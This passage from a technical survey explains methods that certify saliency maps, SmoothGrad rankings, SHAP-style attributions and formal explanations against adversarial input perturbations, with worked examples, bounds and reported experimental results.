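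For 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 0.9 with δ = 0.2, the ReLU's input lies between −0.1 and 0.3. The ReLU's slope, and therefore the gradient of the whole function, could be anything from 0 to 1. This correctly limits the change in the gradient to 1, whereas the linear-region method gives no certificate here.

To certify Loc|ExplSim for a fixed class, the developer picks the end of each interval that is farther from the original gradient and checks that the resulting explanation is still within ε. To rule out a targeted attack, the developer picks the point in each interval closest to the target t. If the resulting explanation is still too far from t, no attack within the radius can produce the target. The targeted certificate is easier to obtain, but it protects only against the targets the developer has checked.

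The intervals can be much wider than necessary. The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x everywhere, so its gradient is always 1. But around x = 0 the method bounds the slope of each ReLU separately, between 0 and 1, and so bounds the gradient between 0 and 2. It doesn't account for exactly one of the two ReLUs being active. These errors accumulate from layer to layer.

The calculation costs about as much as four forward passes, so the developer can also use it in training. Wicker and colleagues minimise

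CE(p(x), y) + α · Σᵢ (bᵢ − aᵢ)

The second term is zero only if the gradient is provably constant throughout the interval, so training pushes the network towards a linear function. When Wicker and colleagues used an extreme penalty, they obtained a linear classifier, whose gradient is the same for every image.

On MNIST, accuracy fell by about 2% for every 0.01 added to the training radius. Wicker and colleagues used 20 target heatmaps, each with a small bright square near a corner, and proved that no image at all could make a fully connected network produce any of them. MNIST digits sit in the middle of the picture, so the corners are of little use to a network, and these targets may be unusually easy to exclude.

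They also trained networks on 28 × 28-pixel medical images with a radius of 0.01 and certified them at 0.025, or about 6/255. Only networks trained with their loss received useful certificates. Accuracy fell by about 3% on chest X-rays, 5% on skin conditions and 20% on blood cells. Only their training produced certificates on two financial datasets as well, where the attacker tried to move a sensitive feature such as gender into the top five features.

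On the chest X-rays, training for certified predictions produced gradient intervals about a hundred times wider than training on the gradient intervals did.

The largest of these networks had just over half a million parameters. The method does not handle pooling or batch normalisation, two common types of layer, and it gives no useful limits for networks as large as VGG-16. Exact solvers would give tighter limits, but the computation they need grows exponentially.

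The forward pass also gives an interval for each class score. If the predicted class's lower limit is above every other class's upper limit, the label cannot change either. On MNIST, Wicker and colleagues found that training on gradient intervals also made many predictions certifiable this way.

### Ranking pixels over noisy copies

Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, treat the network as a black box and certify an average over noisy copies of the image. Their method, Sparsified SmoothGrad, works as follows:

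1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to N copies of the image and compute the simple gradient heatmap of each.
2. In each heatmap, give the highest-scoring pixels, for example the top 10%, a score of 1 and the rest a score of 0.
3. Average the N results, so that each pixel's score is the share of copies in which it was near the top.

Write h̄ᵢ(x) for the exact average, which the method approaches as N grows. If Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, then Φ⁻¹(h̄ᵢ(x)) changes by at most δ/σ when the image moves a Euclidean distance of δ. An attacker can lower one pixel's value by this amount and raise another's by the same amount. Pixel i is therefore certain to stay at or above pixel j if

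Φ( Φ⁻¹(h̄ᵢ(x)) − 2δ/σ ) ≥ h̄ⱼ(x)

With σ = 0.2 and δ = 0.03, a pixel scoring 0.80 stays ahead of every pixel that scores below about 0.71.

These pairwise results give a lower bound on top-k overlap. If k = 10 and the eighth-highest pixel is certain to stay ahead of the twelfth, at least eight of the original top ten remain in the top ten. If only seven remained, three other pixels would have entered, at least one of them from rank 13 or lower. The original top eight would all be ahead of that pixel, so all eight would be in the top ten, which contradicts the assumption that only seven remained. In general, at least i of the top k pixels remain if the i-th is certain to stay ahead of the (2k − i)-th. This certifies Loc|ExplSim with ε = 1 − i/k.

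With a finite number of samples, each measured score may differ from the exact average. The certificate allows for an error of

c = √( ln(2d/(1 − p)) / (2N) )

in each score, and then holds with probability p. For an ImageNet image and p = 0.95, the usual 50 samples give c = 0.395. One pixel would then have to lead another by at least 0.79, which is too much to be useful. Levine and colleagues therefore used 8,192 samples, which reduce c to 0.031 but require 8,192 gradient computations per image.

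The second step, which replaces scores with 0 or 1, is also necessary, because without it the certificates were nearly worthless even with 8,192 samples. Levine and colleagues used it to obtain useful certificates on ImageNet at a Euclidean radius of 0.03, with k set to the top 20% of features. An attacker reaches that radius by changing each of an image's 150,528 values by a fiftieth of a brightness step.

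An explanation can be robust even when its certificate is weak. In attacks on CIFAR-10, a relaxed version of the method was about as robust as a variant that averages squared gradients, although that variant's certificate was close to zero. The certificate also compares the measured heatmap with the exact average for the attacked image, but a user would see another estimate from samples, with its own error.

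Unlike the two gradient certificates, this certificate still applies when an attack changes the predicted label and the system explains the new label. The theorem holds for any explanation with scores between 0 and 1, even one that changes abruptly at the class boundary, because averaging over noise smooths out the change.

The same inequality can certify the prediction if the deployed classifier also takes a vote over noisy copies. If σ = 0.2 and the two leading classes get 90% and 10% of the votes, the leading class stays ahead up to a radius of about 0.26, ignoring sampling error. This is much larger than the radius certified for heatmaps. But the guarantee applies only to the voting classifier, not to the original network's prediction on the clean image.

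Levine and colleagues also tested whether ordinary adversarial training protects simple gradient heatmaps. On MNIST, top-k overlap under a strong attack was 58.5% with adversarial training and 57.3% without it. Hahnemann and colleagues found a large benefit for Grad-CAM, and this result is further evidence that their finding may not apply to gradient heatmaps.

### A limit calculated at a single point

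Wang and Kong (2023), in *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations*, estimate the worst change for larger networks and for Integrated Gradients. Let M be the matrix of the explanation's derivatives at x, and ξ the largest factor by which M can stretch a vector. If the explanation is linear in the ball around x, then for a Euclidean radius δ

‖h(x̃) − h(x)‖ ≤ ξ · δ

For the L∞ norm, the exact maximum is computationally intractable, so the guarantee uses the looser upper bound δ · √(Σᵢⱼ |Pᵢⱼ|), where P = MᵀM.

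Restricting the attacker to inputs with the same label does not lower ξ · δ when only the runner-up class matters. This is because, under the linear assumption, a perturbation v and its opposite −v change the explanation by the same amount, and at least one of them keeps the label.

This limit is not a certificate because it relies on the linear assumption. Wang and Kong use derivatives only at x, whereas Dombrowski and colleagues' bound uses the largest Hessian norm along the path. In the two-feature classifier at (0.5, 0), the explanation's derivative is zero, so Wang and Kong's limit is zero at every radius, but moving x₂ by 0.0314 changes the explanation by 2.

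The same problem appeared in Wang and Kong's experiments, though rarely. Under Euclidean attacks, up to 6.2% of attacked explanations exceeded the limit on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and up to 0.42% on CIFAR-10. They then multiplied the limit by a correction factor, which they measured at one perturbed input per image. No attack exceeded the corrected limit or the L∞ limit. With over 10 million attacks in total, this is good evidence that the estimates are usually high enough, but the experiments tested only known attacks.

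The estimates are useful for comparing defences. The table shows the angle between clean and attacked Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10, for an L∞ radius of 0.1. IGR is Wang and Kong's own training penalty for Integrated Gradients.

| Training | Average angle under attack | Calculated limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PGD | 27° | 45° |
| TRADES | 23° | 36° |
| TRADES with IGR | 23° | 35° |
| IG-NORM | 22° | 35° |
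| AdvAAT | 29° | 39° |
| ART | 31° | 36° |

ART had the largest average angle under attack, so a developer who looked only at the attack results would rank it last, but it had one of the lowest limits on the angle. TRADES, which does not account for explanations, came within about a degree of the lowest limit. PGD training had the highest limit.

### Limits for SHAP and other removal methods

The gradient certificates do not cover LIME or SHAP, which measure how the prediction changes when features are removed. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) derives limits for such methods from the smoothness of the model, assuming that the class score never changes more than L times as fast as the input, for some constant L.

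Suppose the method removes a feature by replacing its value with a baseline value or with values from other inputs. The score with some features removed is then an average of ordinary class scores, so it also changes at most L times as fast as the input. A Shapley value is a weighted average of differences between two such scores, one with the feature and one without it. An attacker with a Euclidean radius of δ can change each of the two by at most Lδ, and therefore each Shapley value by at most 2Lδ. For all d features together,

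‖h(x̃) − h(x)‖ ≤ 2√d · L · δ

This is the Lip definition with K = 2√d · L, and it holds for every pair of inputs when the explained class is fixed. The same constant applies to occlusion, which removes one feature at a time. For RISE, half of K is enough because it averages the scores of only the masked images in which the feature is visible. For LIME, K depends on how it samples and weights its variants.

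Once L is known, the limit needs no computation for individual images, but it is weak for high-dimensional inputs. With 3,072 features and δ = 0.03, a guarantee of ε = 0.1 requires an L of at most 0.03. At that L, the image would have to move a Euclidean distance of about 27, roughly half the distance from an all-black image to an all-white one, before the class probability could fall from 0.9 to 0.1. With ten features, an L of about 0.5 would give the same guarantee. A safe value of L is also hard to find for a deep network, because multiplying the limits of its layers usually gives a figure far too high.

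A method can avoid unrealistic inputs, such as LIME's grey-patched images, by drawing the missing values from their distribution given the remaining features. This replaces L with L + 2BM in the limit, where B is the largest absolute score and M measures how quickly that distribution changes with the remaining features. For two standardised normal features with a correlation of 0.99, M is about 5, so with B = 1 the constant rises from L to about L + 10. Neighbouring pixels are often strongly correlated too, so more realistic removal can weaken the guarantee considerably.

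A known L can also certify the prediction. If L applies to every class score and the predicted class's score exceeds every other class's score by more than 2Lδ, no attack within δ can change the label.

### Formal explanations

All these limits concern how far a heatmap moves, without establishing that its scores describe the model correctly. A formal explanation is a set of features that provably guarantees the prediction. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, define it relative to a distance δ. A set E guarantees the prediction if

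for every x̃ with ‖x̃ − x‖ ≤ δ: if x̃ᵢ = xᵢ for all i in E, then F(x̃) = F(x)

E is an explanation if it loses this property when any feature is dropped from it.

In their example, a classifier predicts class 1 if 0 < x₁ < 2 and 4x₁ ≥ x₂ + x₃, and class 0 otherwise. The input is (1, 1, 1), and the attacker can make absolute changes that sum to at most δ = 1. Setting x₁ to 0 flips the prediction. If x₁ stays at 1, x₂ + x₃ can reach at most 3, which is below 4, so the prediction holds. The explanation is therefore {x₁}.

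These explanations and adversarial examples are exactly dual. A set of features is an attack set if an attacker can flip the prediction within δ by changing only those features, and no smaller part of the set is enough. An explanation must contain at least one feature from every attack set. Otherwise, the attacker could change a whole attack set without touching the explanation. Conversely, any set that contains a feature from every attack set blocks them all and guarantees the prediction. For instance, if the attack sets are {1, 2} and {1, 3}, the explanations are {1} and {2, 3}. The same rule recovers the attack sets from the explanations.

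Huang and Marques-Silva credit Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) with an earlier result linking explanations to adversarial examples. That result concerned explanations that apply to the whole input space and did not involve a distance δ.

Because of this duality, a developer can compute an explanation with a tool that finds adversarial examples. The procedure starts with all features fixed and releases them one at a time. After each release, the tool checks whether an adversarial example exists within δ. If one does, the procedure fixes that feature again. The tool must also be able to prove that no adversarial example exists, which PGD cannot do. If the tool runs out of time, the procedure fixes the feature again, so the final set of fixed features still guarantees the prediction but may be larger than necessary.

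This takes one query per feature, and each query can be slow. According to Huang and Marques-Silva, earlier methods could explain networks with about 20 ReLUs. They tested their own method on 45 networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with 300 ReLUs and five input features. At radii of 0.05 and 0.1, they allowed up to 80 minutes per query, so one explanation could take more than six hours. An ImageNet image would need 150,528 queries on a far larger network.

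A formal explanation guarantees the prediction only if the features in it do not change. An ordinary attacker can change any feature, so the guarantee does not rule out any of the four attack goals. The explanation is more useful when a developer can protect certain inputs, such as particular sensors, and wants to know which ones are enough to guarantee the prediction.

If no adversarial example exists within distance δ of the input, the explanation is the empty set, because the prediction holds even when no features are fixed. A doctor would learn that the prediction is robust, but not which features it depends on.

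Formal explanations can also be unstable. In the example with δ = 2, the explanation at (1, 1, 1) is {x₁}, because x₂ + x₃ can reach at most 4. At (1, 1.1, 1), the sum can reach 4.1, and changing x₂ or x₃ alone is enough to flip the prediction. The explanation is then {x₁, x₂, x₃}. Both explanations are correct, but changing one feature by 0.1 triples the number of features in the explanation.

### Which attacks each guarantee excludes

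The table assumes a system that explains its current prediction, and uses the certified ε as the threshold for altering an explanation.

| Guarantee | What it covers | Prediction-only | Explanation-preserving | Prediction-preserving | Dual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear region | explanation | possible | possible | excluded | possible |
| Intervals for the gradient | explanation | possible | possible | excluded | possible |
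| Lipschitz limit for removal methods | explanation | possible | possible | excluded | possible |
| Top-k overlap over noisy copies | explanation | possible | possible | excluded | excluded |
| Any of the above, plus a certificate for the prediction | both | excluded | excluded | excluded | excluded |
| Limit calculated at a single point | neither (estimate only) | possible | possible | possible | possible |
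| Formal explanation | prediction, if certain features stay fixed | possible | possible | possible | possible |

To combine two certificates, the developer has to use the same norm and radius for both. An L∞ certificate at 0.025 also covers every Euclidean attack up to 0.025, but a Euclidean certificate at 0.03 on an ImageNet image covers L∞ attacks only up to about 0.00008.

Both certificates also have to hold for the same photograph. If 80% of photographs have a certified prediction and 70% have a certified explanation, the share with both could be from 50% to 70%. A developer who wants to exclude all four attack goals should report that share directly.
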